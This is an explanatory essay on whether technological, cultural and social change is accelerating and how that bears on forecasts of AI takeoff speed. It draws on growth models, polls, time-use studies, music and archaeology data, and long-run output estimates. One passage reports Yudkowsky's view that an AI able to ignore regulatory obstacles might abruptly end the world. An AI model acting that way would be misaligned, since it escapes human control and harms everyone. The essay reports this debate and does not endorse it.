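# Is technological and social change accelerating, and what does that imply for AI takeoff?

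## What accelerating change and AI takeoff mean

Accelerating change is the idea that technology, and society with it, develops at an ever faster pace. AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, or to an economy that such AI has transformed. Researchers disagree sharply about how fast that transition would be. The two ideas developed together, and people still use one to argue for the other. Whether the argument works depends on the kind of change measured and the kind of takeoff meant.

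### Where the belief came from

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief in accelerating change back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the rate at which coal extraction was doubling into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

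Adams described a trend, and in 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not require change to have been accelerating beforehand. An intelligence explosion could start in a stagnant economy, and it could fail to happen even in a booming one if each improvement made the next too hard to find.

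Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, used both. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century". In the *Whole Earth Review* version of the essay, *The coming technological Singularity*, he relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware to forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, so the date was wrong, though perhaps not by much. Vinge also expected competition to help bring this about, since people with so much to gain would stop at nothing to build such machines first. He called the outcome a "singularity", a term from mathematics, but Vinge (2005) explained that nothing need become infinite. He meant a change different in kind from any earlier technological change.

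The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats accelerating change as something close to a law of nature, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He argues that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a successor then grows even faster, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. His chart of milestones extends this trend from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a Singularity in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more modestly that a radical transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible, neither of which is guaranteed.

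Fisher and Severini conclude that believers and sceptics disagree mainly about the philosophy of history and much less about the technology. This slightly understates how empirical the dispute is, because some assumptions on each side are claims about growth rates, which economists can measure.

Two inferences need testing. The first is that change is accelerating, so we should expect a fast takeoff. The second is that progress is slowing, so we should not, and it relies on productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It rises when workers become more skilled, when they get more or better equipment, or when firms find ways to produce more with the same people and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left over after economists have accounted for growth in labour and capital. Economists generally treat it as the best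 proxy for technology, although it also includes the effects of anything they failed to count. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) describes how productivity growth dropped across the developed world in the early 1970s and, for the most part, never returned to its earlier highs, although productivity itself kept rising.

### Levels, growth rates and curves

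If acceleration means a rising growth rate, where the growth rate is the proportional change per year, then a quantity can rise by a larger amount every year without accelerating. The table shows four invented series that all start at 100 and grow by 3% in their first year. The last two columns show what happens in the year after year 30.

| Series | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 30 | Amount added next year | Growth next year |
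|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 3 every year | 115 | 130 | 190 | 3 | 1.6% |
| S-shaped: levels off at 1,000 | 116 | 134 | 229 | 6 | 2.6% |
| Exponential: grows 3% every year | 116 | 134 | 243 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Hyperbolic: growth rate rises in step with the level | 117 | 142 | 883 | 312 | 35% |

The exponential series grows by the same percentage every year, so it takes about 23 years to double whether it starts from 100 or from 100,000. Measured by percentage growth, only the hyperbolic series accelerates, and the linear one slows down. Someone living through the exponential series might well feel that things were speeding up, though, because it adds 3 in its first year and more than 7 in its thirty-first. Absolute amounts also matter for some purposes. A regulator who has to review every new drug cares how many arrive each year, whatever percentage they add to the existing stock.

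Ord writes the main curves as one equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. If r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. If r = 1, doubling A doubles its speed of growth, which makes growth exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

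The hyperbolic series in the table has r = 2. Its first doubling takes about 17 years, its second about eight and a half, and its third about four. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 34 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The usual view is that a hyperbola may fit some stretch of history better than an exponential, until some factor outside the formula changes the trend.

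Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth ever becoming infinite. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises forever but stays finite at every date. This growth is superexponential, meaning faster than any exponential, but not hyperbolic. Shortening doubling times in a data series are therefore evidence of acceleration, but much weaker evidence of a singularity.

Adding a term that slows growth to the exponential equation gives an S-curve, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term reduces growth by 1% when A is at 1% of the ceiling and by half when A is at half the ceiling, so the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. In the table, a ceiling of 1,000 has made almost no difference by year 10. In year 5 all four series lie between 115 and 117, and a measurement error of 2% would be enough to make them indistinguishable.

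A short run of data therefore cannot show what kind of growth is happening. That takes a long run, or some knowledge of the mechanism, including what feeds back into growth and what might run out. Kurzweil answers the ceiling problem by saying that a new technology always arrives to take over from the old. This is a claim about mechanism, and the smoothness of past curves does not prove it. His law is also oddly named, because the overall pattern, as Fisher and Severini describe it, is constant exponential growth, in which the proportional rate does not increase.

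### Four processes with different speeds

"Technological change" covers several processes, which need not move at the same pace. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides development and diffusion into two steps each.

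Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Product development turns a method into something people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in. The product then spreads among users, who have to learn what it is good for and where it fails. Institutions also adjust, as firms reorganise and legislatures and professions change their rules. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs each process with a measure: invention with benchmarks, product development with studies of whether professionals work better with a tool, early use with surveys, and institutional adjustment with economic indicators.

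The gaps between these processes can be wide. In a conversation that O'Reilly summarised in 2025, Narayanan gave the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. About a year after the first one came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. Institutions can lag much further behind than users. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, according to the follow-up essay, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

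From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, and they reject fast takeoff. They think this holds even if invention speeds up without limit, because people and organisations would still set the pace of every later step. The argument is strong for any effect that depends on customers, hospitals or courts. It is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a model can be its first user and doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building powerful AI also runs into obstacles outside the system, which better design won't remove.

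### Two senses of takeoff

In one sense, takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reviews an earlier forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress of this kind can be continuous and still very fast.

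The other sense of takeoff concerns world output. In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test, quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% for 2026, ABC News reports, and at that rate output takes almost 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff thus involves growth at about six times that rate. The word "slow" is also misleading because Christiano and Bostrom use it differently. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate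 one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of past world output for growth that would fail Christiano's test, scaled to the slower growth of earlier times. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without first having doubled over a four-thousand-year period. A second probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the beginnings of agriculture, though the figures are sparse. The group found no later case, so a fast takeoff in this sense would be the first in about five thousand years.

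Fairly small differences can change the result of the test. A comment, evidently by Christiano, under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI has grown from about 1% of human output to 100%. That almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output had grown fivefold each year, the one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only a third of human output, with no four-year doubling before it, and the takeoff would have been fast. The commenter had once given fast takeoff a 30% chance and now gave it 40–50%, with nearly all of that on scenarios close to the boundary.

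In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will precede any extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse AI would already transform the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the dangers of AI, accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will be selecting AI for it.

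Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and habit keep output on its trend. He notes that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He mainly expected growth of around 5% a year until an AI that could ignore such obstacles abruptly ended the world, in which case the growth statistics would give no warning.

If Yudkowsky is even partly right, the two senses of takeoff, in capability and in economic output, can diverge widely. A related comment on the essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that reasons to expect slow economic effects are evidence against a gradual takeoff that shows up in output, but leave open a gradual takeoff in capability that does not. Both popular inferences tend to ignore this difference. Productivity statistics reflect a technology only after it has been built into products and adopted by users and institutions,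 while AI benchmarks measure only invention. Forecasting one from a trend in the other requires a further argument about how the two connect.

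## How fast people think society is changing, and how fast it is

Most people who feel that change is speeding up are going by how life seems to them rather than by growth rates. Pollsters have asked about this impression for almost fifty years, and the answers matter here because forecasters sometimes treat the feeling as evidence of a trend.

### Polls on the pace of change

In October 2026, 83% of Americans said that the world is changing too fast, according to Ipsos' *Global Affairs*. That was up slightly from a year earlier and the highest share Ipsos had ever recorded. In Ipsos' *In Search of a New Consensus* (2024), more than eight in ten people across 50 markets felt the same. But Ipsos lists this complaint among the constants of public opinion, alongside worry about data privacy, rather than as a trend.

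In 1970, Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* popularised the complaint that society changes too fast. Since 1979, American surveys have asked people whether they agree that science makes our way of life change too fast. According to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018), 53% agreed in 1979, before most people had used a computer. The share fell to 37% in 1990 and 33% in 2004, then rose to 51% by 2016. Agreement was lowest while the internet was spreading, which suggests that these answers don't track the pace of technology. Some of the later rise may come from a change of pollster, since agreement jumped from 33% to 44% between 2004 and 2006, when a different organisation took over the survey.

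NORC's *Americans’ Evolving Views on Science* (2025), however, reports that the share of Americans who thought science was changing life too quickly fell from 41% in 1998 to 29% in September 2025. Some of that drop may come from a change in survey method. Interviewers asked the question in person in 1998, whereas 94% of the 2025 respondents answered online, and people may be readier to agree with a statement read aloud to them. Pew Research Center's *A third of Americans say developments in science are changing our way* (2023) puts the share at a third.

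The 83% and 29% figures come from the same country within about a year, but the questions differed, and a question about "the world" covers wars and prices, which a question about "science" leaves out. The answer options probably matter too, because a bare statement can attract agreement from people with no strong view, many of whom may choose "about right" when it is offered. In 2024, 63% of EU citizens agreed that science changes our lives too fast, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked Europeans whether technological change in Europe was too fast, too slow or about right. About 33% said too fast, 47% said about right and 20% said too slow.

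AI is an exception. In a February 2026 survey that did offer the middle option, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Opinion also varies with scientific knowledge. In 2018, 61% of Americans who did badly on a quiz of basic scientific facts agreed that science changes life too fast, against 36% of those who did well (National Science Board, 2020), though both groups were living through the same technological change. Calling change "too fast" is partly a statement of preference, so someone who thinks the pace has been steady for decades can still agree. None of these polls measures whether people think the pace has risen.

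### Judging change from memory

In a study published in 2022, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana tested whether people know how much public opinion has changed. Mastroianni describes the study in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. They asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had shifted, then found 51 survey questions on those topics that pollsters had asked national samples at least ten years apart. Each person in a representative sample of 943 Americans then saw 20 of the questions and estimated how people had answered them in the earliest and latest years on record.

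The average guess was off on 98% of the questions. People overestimated the change on 57% of them, underestimated it on about 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. They thought, for instance, that support for banning assault weapons had risen from about 48% to 58%, when it had fallen from 58% to 48%. Older people, who had lived through more of the period, did no better than younger ones. A second study suggested that people made these errors because they assumed the past was very conservative and the present much more liberal. They overestimated change most on the issues they saw as most political.

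In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) reanalysed these data together with data from two similar studies and judged people's perceptions much more favourably. Across issues, perceived change correlated with actual change at about 0.7 in all three datasets, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When people guessed that an opinion had changed, they got the direction right 70% of the time.

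Both results can be true. If everybody guessed that each opinion had moved one and a half times as far as it had, the correlation would be perfect and every guess would be wrong. People seem to know roughly which attitudes have moved a lot, but they are poor at judging by how much. They don't always exaggerate, since Vartanova and colleagues found that people underestimate the fastest changes, such as the shift on gay marriage.

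Both analyses compare only two dates, so they are less useful for judging acceleration than they might seem. A person could estimate perfectly how far opinion moved between 1980 and 2020 without knowing whether it moved faster in the second half of that period. The overestimates do show that people can have a strong impression of change where little took place.

The feeling that the years are racing by is even weaker evidence that society is speeding up. Marc Wittmann and Sandra Lehnhoff (2005) asked 499 people aged 14 to 94 how quickly time seemed to pass. People of all ages said it passed quickly, and older adults were somewhat more likely to feel that the last ten years had passed quickly. One common explanation is that people judge a past period by how many distinct memories it left, and routine years leave few. If so, years full of novelty should seem long when people look back, and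 a decade that seemed short would suggest that rather little had changed in the person's own life. Another explanation, for which Steve Janssen, Makiko Naka and William Friedman (2013) found some support, is that people who feel short of time also feel that time passes faster. Both explanations could hold even if society were not speeding up. People can misjudge speed even in their own work, as software developers did when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

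### Rosa's three accelerations and the pace of life

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has the most developed theory of why modern life feels fast. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he distinguishes three things that people lump together when they feel that life is fast.

Technological acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. For example, an email crosses a continent in seconds, while a letter took days. The acceleration of social change means what people know about their world goes out of date sooner. Rosa's main examples are work and the family. Trades and households once lasted for generations, later a typical adult had one occupation and one marriage, and now many people go through several of each. The acceleration of the pace of life means people fit more actions and experiences into a day by hurrying, skipping breaks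 or doing several things at once.

The third seems puzzling, because faster technology should leave people with time to spare. Rosa argues that the amount people do has grown more than the speed at which they do it. For example, if email halves the time each message takes but people handle three times as many messages, they spend 50% more time on messages than they did on letters.

Researchers can check this claim about how people spend their hours against diaries in which people write down what they did throughout a day. In the United States, Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) found that leisure increased between 1965 and 2003, by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Free time could still have become more hectic, which would fit Rosa's theory. Oriel Sullivan and Jonathan Gershuny (2018) looked for this in British diaries from 2000 and 2015, counting how often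 people switched activities and how often they did two things at once, and found no general speed-up. But diaries of this kind divide the day into ten-minute slots, so they would miss a five-second glance at a phone, and phone use is where one would most expect to find fragmented time.

Many people feel rushed, but the sociologist Judy Wajcman argues in *Pressed for Time* (2015) that speed does not affect everyone alike. The people short of time tend to be working parents, especially mothers, and averages hide this. A couple with two jobs has less time left between them than a couple with one earner, even if no individual works longer than before. Wajcman adds that scattered working hours make it harder to find time together, and that parents now expect to spend more time with their children. This kind of time shortage comes from how households and employers divide up work, so it could get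 worse even without new technology.

Wajcman also denies that a device has one built-in effect on time. A mobile phone can extend work into the evening, but it can also save a parent a wasted journey. This objection seems right, and it weakens any direct inference from faster machines to faster lives. It does not affect Rosa's first kind of acceleration, which nobody disputes, and it does not settle whether the second is happening. To settle that, researchers need a way to measure how fast a culture changes.

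### Songs, cars and finches

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) compared the pace of cultural change with that of animal evolution. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their four collections: 17,094 songs that entered the American Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles that the British Medical Journal published between 1960 and 2008. The team tracked scores of traits in each collection, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars, and topics in the novels and articles. They compared how these traits changed with changes in well-studied animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth. Biologists had chosen these animals because they hoped to see evolution happen within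 decades, so the animals' rates of change are something like the upper limit for natural evolution.

The comparison used the haldane, which expresses change in standard deviations per generation. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. If the wheelbases of cars on sale have a standard deviation of 20 cm and the average lengthens by 2 cm in one generation of cars, the rate is 0.1 haldanes. With this unit, one can compare changes in beaks with changes in guitar sounds, but the same change gives a lower rate in a more varied population. Pop songs differ so much in any given year that the average song can change noticeably without producing a high rate.

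By this measure, the cultural collections changed about as fast as the animals. As Leroi put it, "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later, and returns. The team suggests that audiences prefer things that are a little new but mostly familiar, which keeps artists and manufacturers close to a slowly moving average.

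These results may not hold for technology. According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), the team had no data on computers or mobile phones, and Leroi expects that computers would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast. The measurements of medicine also miss some progress because they only count topics. Doctors in 2008 were often writing about the same general topics as doctors in 1960, but they had far better treatments.

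Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, objected to the choice of animals because they reproduce about once a year. He argued that culture should be compared with a species whose generations are as long as ours, and that a moth that took twenty years to breed would evolve far more slowly. On this view, culture that evolves as fast as moths and finches is evolving very fast by human standards, so a headline like *Human cultural evolution found to be just as slow as biological evolution* (2020) is misleading. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolve faster than human bodies do, but he defended the comparison by arguing that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write and release.

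Perreault is right about what matters for people, because they experience both cultural and biological change over the same lifespan. But the disagreement is about how fast culture changes on average, and neither side's comparison shows whether culture is changing faster than it used to.

### Why the recent past looks faster

Perreault's own research bears on that directly. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature, for things like the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the diameter of pipe stems, and compared them with 503 rates for animal bodies. He measured them in darwins:

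rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithms make the measure proportional, so an arrowhead and a longhouse that both grow by 10% in the same time get the same value.

Perreault found that the measured rate depends heavily on the time between the two measurements. The table gives typical values from the statistical model he fitted to the data, counting both growth and shrinkage as change.

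| Interval | Technologies, in darwins | Technologies, total change | Animals, in darwins | Animals, total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 1% | 76,104 | 1% |
| 1 year | 21,989 | 2.2% | 14,707 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 42% | 60.9 | 6% |

A typical technology changes at 21,989 darwins when measured over one year, but at less than a sixtieth of that rate when measured over a thousand years. If a pot's walls started 1 cm thick and kept thickening at the one-year rate, they would be about 35,000 km thick after a thousand years. At the typical thousand-year rate, they would be 1.4 cm thick. The rate is lower over long intervals partly because potters make their pots a bit thicker, then a bit thinner again, and a long-term measurement includes only the net change. There is also a limit to how thick a useful pot can be, so the measured rate must eventually fall as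 the interval gets longer.

In Perreault's data, the measured rate of change is about a quarter as high when the interval between measurements is ten times as long. Suppose archaeologists can compare nineteenth-century pots at ten-year intervals, but prehistoric pots only at thousand-year intervals. They will measure change about sixteen times as fast in the nineteenth-century pots, even if potters in both periods changed their work equally quickly. Older remains generally have less precise dates, so change in the archaeological record will seem to accelerate towards the present whether or not it really did. Perreault says this explains at least part of the apparent speed-up, so some real acceleration may remain when the intervals are matched.

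The effect also partly reconciles his findings with Leroi's. Over a single year, technologies change only about 50% faster than animals, but over a thousand years they change almost six times as fast. A study of fast-breeding animals over a few decades should therefore find a small gap.

The same caution applies within a single lifetime. People remember last year's fashions in detail but those of thirty years ago only vaguely, so they count every recent reversal but only the net change from long ago. This would make change seem fast to people living in any period, though nobody seems to have tested whether memory resembles an archaeological record in this way.

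### Did music have revolutions?

A change in pace should be easier to detect in a series with even intervals, such as the pop charts. In *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015), Matthias Mauch and colleagues divided the Hot 100 from 1960 to 2010 into three-month periods and compared the harmonies and sounds of each period with those of every other. They reported three "revolutions", around 1964, 1983 and 1991, when music changed four to six times as fast at the peak as in the trough that followed.

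*You say you found a revolution*, by Underwood, Long and colleagues, reanalyzed the data and found a statistical mistake. Mauch's team had tested whether a burst of change was larger than chance would produce by shuffling the quarters into random order and measuring the bursts in the shuffled series. But music from 1992 will always resemble music from 1991 more than music from 1965, and shuffling destroys that continuity. Any real history therefore looks revolutionary compared with a shuffled one, and the original test marked every quarter in fifty years as a significant moment of change.

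Underwood and colleagues instead shuffled comparisons only with others that spanned the same length of time, such as one-quarter gaps with other one-quarter gaps. The bursts around 1983 and 1991 remained significant, but the one around 1964, when the Beatles and other British bands arrived in America, did not. They also found a significant slowdown after 1995, which the original test could not have detected. Change ran at 171% of the average pace in the early 1990s and 29% in the early 2000s, so the sixfold difference is due more to slow change in the later period than to fast change in the earlier one.

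In the best-known measurement of how fast popular culture changes, the pace rose and fell over fifty years without sustained acceleration. The data end in 2010, just before people began finding much of their music through streaming and social media.

### Shorter bursts of attention

Topics now gain and lose public attention faster, which may be what many people are noticing. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) measured how long topics stay popular. In 2013, a hashtag that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for 17.5 hours on average. By 2016, the average was 11.9 hours, about a third less. The paper found similar patterns in phrases from a century of books, forty years of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions. Topics rose and fell more steeply, while the height of a typical peak stayed about the same.

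To explain this, the researchers built a model in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention. A topic gains attention because people imitate one another, and loses it as they tire of it and newer topics appear. When people in the model produce and consume material faster, they tire of each topic sooner and move on to the next. The bursts of attention get shorter even though people's capacity for attention hasn't shrunk.

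Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no such acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or in citations of scientific papers, which suggests that it occurs mainly in news and entertainment, where novelty is much of the appeal. The Twitter series also covers only three years, and the platform was changing during that time. Still, the pattern is consistent across several independent sources, and *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) also concludes, from how albums rise and fall in the charts, that cultural processes are accelerating.

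This is compatible with Leroi's finding that chart music is conservative. He measured what songs sound like, while the chart researchers measured how fast one record replaces another, and records can replace one another faster while sounding much like their predecessors. Someone who follows the news or the charts closely will meet more new items each week than a generation ago and may reasonably say that things are speeding up, even if the content itself changes no faster. But this faster turnover is a poor basis for forecasting technology, because a drop in how long a hashtag lasts, from 17 hours to 12, doesn't show how quickly engineers can build better machines.

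### Changing minds and changing generations

Attitudes matter more than hashtags because laws and institutions eventually depend on them. Public opinion can shift because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Demographers call the second process generational or cohort replacement, and its speed is roughly limited by how fast people die and come of age.

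If adult life lasts about sixty years, one adult in sixty is replaced each year. If 20% of those who die support some reform and 80% of those who come of age do, replacement raises support by one percentage point a year. But a sixty-point gap between generations is enormous. With a more ordinary gap of twenty points, support would rise by a third of a point a year, or ten points in thirty years.

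Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose much faster than that. Gallup found 27% in favour in 1996 and 71% in 2022, a rise of about 1.7 points a year, so many people must have changed their minds. Dawn Michelle Baunach (2011) attributed about two thirds of the change between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their views and one third to younger generations replacing older ones.

American opinion on abortion has changed far more slowly than opinion on same-sex marriage. Mastroianni notes that Americans were already split on abortion in the 1970s and that decades of campaigning barely moved opinion until 2022, when the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right and support for legal abortion rose. Younger and older Americans have also disagreed less about abortion than about same-sex marriage, so generational replacement could do little to change overall opinion. Both issues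 had determined activists, constant news coverage and the same fast-improving communications technology. If technology set the speed at which attitudes change, it is hard to see why opinion on the two issues moved at such different speeds.

In *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested whether people actively update their views or settle them early in life. They used surveys that put the same questions to the same people several times between 2006 and 2014. People who update their views should tend to keep a new answer after changing it, while people with settled views should drift back to their old one. Across 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour, the results were mixed but fitted settled views better. Most changes were short-lived or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common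 among younger people and on prominent public issues, a pattern that fits same-sex marriage.

Most attitudes therefore probably change at closer to the pace of generational replacement than the pace of the news, and that replacement is, if anything, slowing. As people live longer and have fewer children, a smaller share of adults is replaced each year. Lengthening adult life from fifty years to seventy lowers the annual share from 2% to 1.4%. Institutions can adjust before opinion does, but where a change in the law has to wait for a new generation of voters, faster technology will not make it happen sooner.

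## Long-run economic growth and lists of milestones

Polls and pop charts cover a few decades. Claims that change has been accelerating throughout history rest on two kinds of much longer records: lists of major events going back billions of years, and estimates of past population and economic output. The lists are almost worthless as evidence. The population and output estimates do show acceleration, but not whether it was gradual or came in a few jumps.

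### Milestone charts

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. One of his charts uses a list of milestones by Theodore Modis, in which life on Earth began 4 billion years ago and cells with a nucleus appeared 2 billion years later. Farming came 11,000 years ago, followed about 6,000 years later by the wheel and writing. The industrial revolution came only 125 years before radio, cars and aeroplanes. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

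Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, turned these gaps into rates by dividing one by each gap, which gives milestones per year. He found that one formula fits almost perfectly:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This is a hyperbola, so Kurzweil is wrong to call the trend exponential. Korotayev then analyzed a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without using any of Modis's sources, and got nearly the same formula, which reaches infinity in 2027. He had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but the match persuaded him that they had found a real regularity.

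A simpler explanation is that the curve may come from how people choose milestones. With a numerator of 2, the gap after each event is half the time left until 2029, so each milestone is about half as old as the one before. Anyone who picks roughly one event for each halving of the distance to the present will get this curve, whatever happened in history. People do tend to pick events this way, because they know more about recent times and care more about what led to their own. Modis's list has three milestones for the twentieth century but only one, dated to 430 million years ago, for the first vertebrates, trees, insects and reptiles. It also includes the first orangutan, presumably because orangutans are related to us.

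A list made like this will always bunch up near the date it was made. A scholar in 1500 with the same habits would have found history accelerating towards infinity around 1500. Modis and Panov worked independently, but both in the early 2000s. They chose rather different events: between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev thinks it impressive that such different lists give the same curve, but we would also expect this if the curve came from the way people choose events.

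Korotayev does not expect technology to explode in 2029. He points to a precedent from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. Population stayed close to the curve until the early 1970s, then fell increasingly below it. Korotayev argues that evolution and technology as a whole have also begun to slow, and that the supposed singularity marks a turning point towards slower change. However, his evidence for a slowdown comes mainly from population, with little from the milestones.

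### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a reason why population might follow such a curve. His model starts with a farming economy that has a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × pᵅ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. A larger population therefore has less food per person unless technology improves.

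Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better farming makes people richer for a while, but they have more surviving children until income falls back to where it started, so the lasting result is a larger population. If α is two thirds, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people.

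More people then produce more ideas. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An invention also costs the same whether one farm uses it or a million do. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is how productive each person is at inventing. Since population grows in step with technology, this gives

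growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate of population is thus proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic case of Ord's equation, with r = 2.

Ideas spread between countries, so the most populous countries do not necessarily grow fastest. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich mainly because it can use what the rest of the world has invented.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population since one million BC. He found that population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and that this relationship accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with those predicted from this relationship alone.

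| Date | World population | Actual growth per year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

A correlation like this could also arise if technological progress had sped up by itself and population had followed. Kremer calculated that technology would then have to improve about eight times as fast after each doubling of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but it did not start improving eight times as fast. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those that started with more land, and therefore more people, had faster technological change. This second test is valuable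 because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve, although few societies were isolated long enough to be included.

### A forecast of infinity in 2047

Over the last century or two, technology has made people richer as well as more numerous, so population is no longer a good measure of the economy's size. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore studied world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, his model is

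growth rate = s × outputᴮ

where s is a constant and B is Ord's r minus 1, so B is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's model. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On this estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

The random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars, and their effects carry forward. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When Roodman started the simulations from actual output in 2019, half of them reached infinite output by 2047, and almost all eventually did. Other choices of data moved the median date to 2041 or 2060.

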